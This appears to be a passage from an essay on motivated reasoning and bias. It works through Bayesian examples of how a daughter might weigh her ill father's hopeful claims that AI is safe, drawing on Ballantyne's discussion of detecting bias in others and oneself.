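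If the father says that language models have proved easy to steer, his daughter can first check the evidence. His heart disease doesn't affect whether the claim is true. She should also ask what he has left out, because motivated reasoners often collect sound arguments for only one side.

If a hopeful father tells his daughter that AI is safe without giving reasons, she has only his word, so his motive matters more. If she starts out undecided, at 50%, and he would call AI safe 90% of the time when it is safe and 60% of the time when it isn't, his reassurance should raise her confidence that it is safe to 60% (0.9 / 1.5). The same reassurance from someone with no stake, who would also call AI safe 90% of the time when it is but only 20% of the time when it isn't, should raise it to about 82% (0.9 / 1.1). She can give her father's reassurance less weight, but she shouldn't treat it as evidence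 that AI is dangerous. If he said that AI was dangerous despite his hopes, her confidence that it is safe should fall to 20% (0.1 / 0.5), a change of 30 percentage points compared with 10 for his reassurance.

The daughter also needs a good reason to think her father is biased. Ballantyne discusses a man at a school music contest who insists that his own son played best. A stranger can reasonably discount his opinion, but has less reason to if the man is a professional judge trained to avoid favoritism. People also see bias more readily in others than in themselves, especially in others who disagree with them. In one study that Ballantyne cites, students who opposed the American president's decision to invade Iraq thought he was more biased by self-interest than those who supported it did. The daughter may fear AI as much as her father longs for it, so she should check her own estimate in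 the same way.

Finally, she can use the removed-benefit test to help find out whether he has lowered his estimate of the danger or accepted the danger. If he has lowered his estimate, they should look again at the evidence about AI. If he thinks a cure is worth a 10% risk, accusing him of wishful thinking doesn't address his reasoning. She could ask instead how likely AI is to cure him in time, and why she should have to share the risk.
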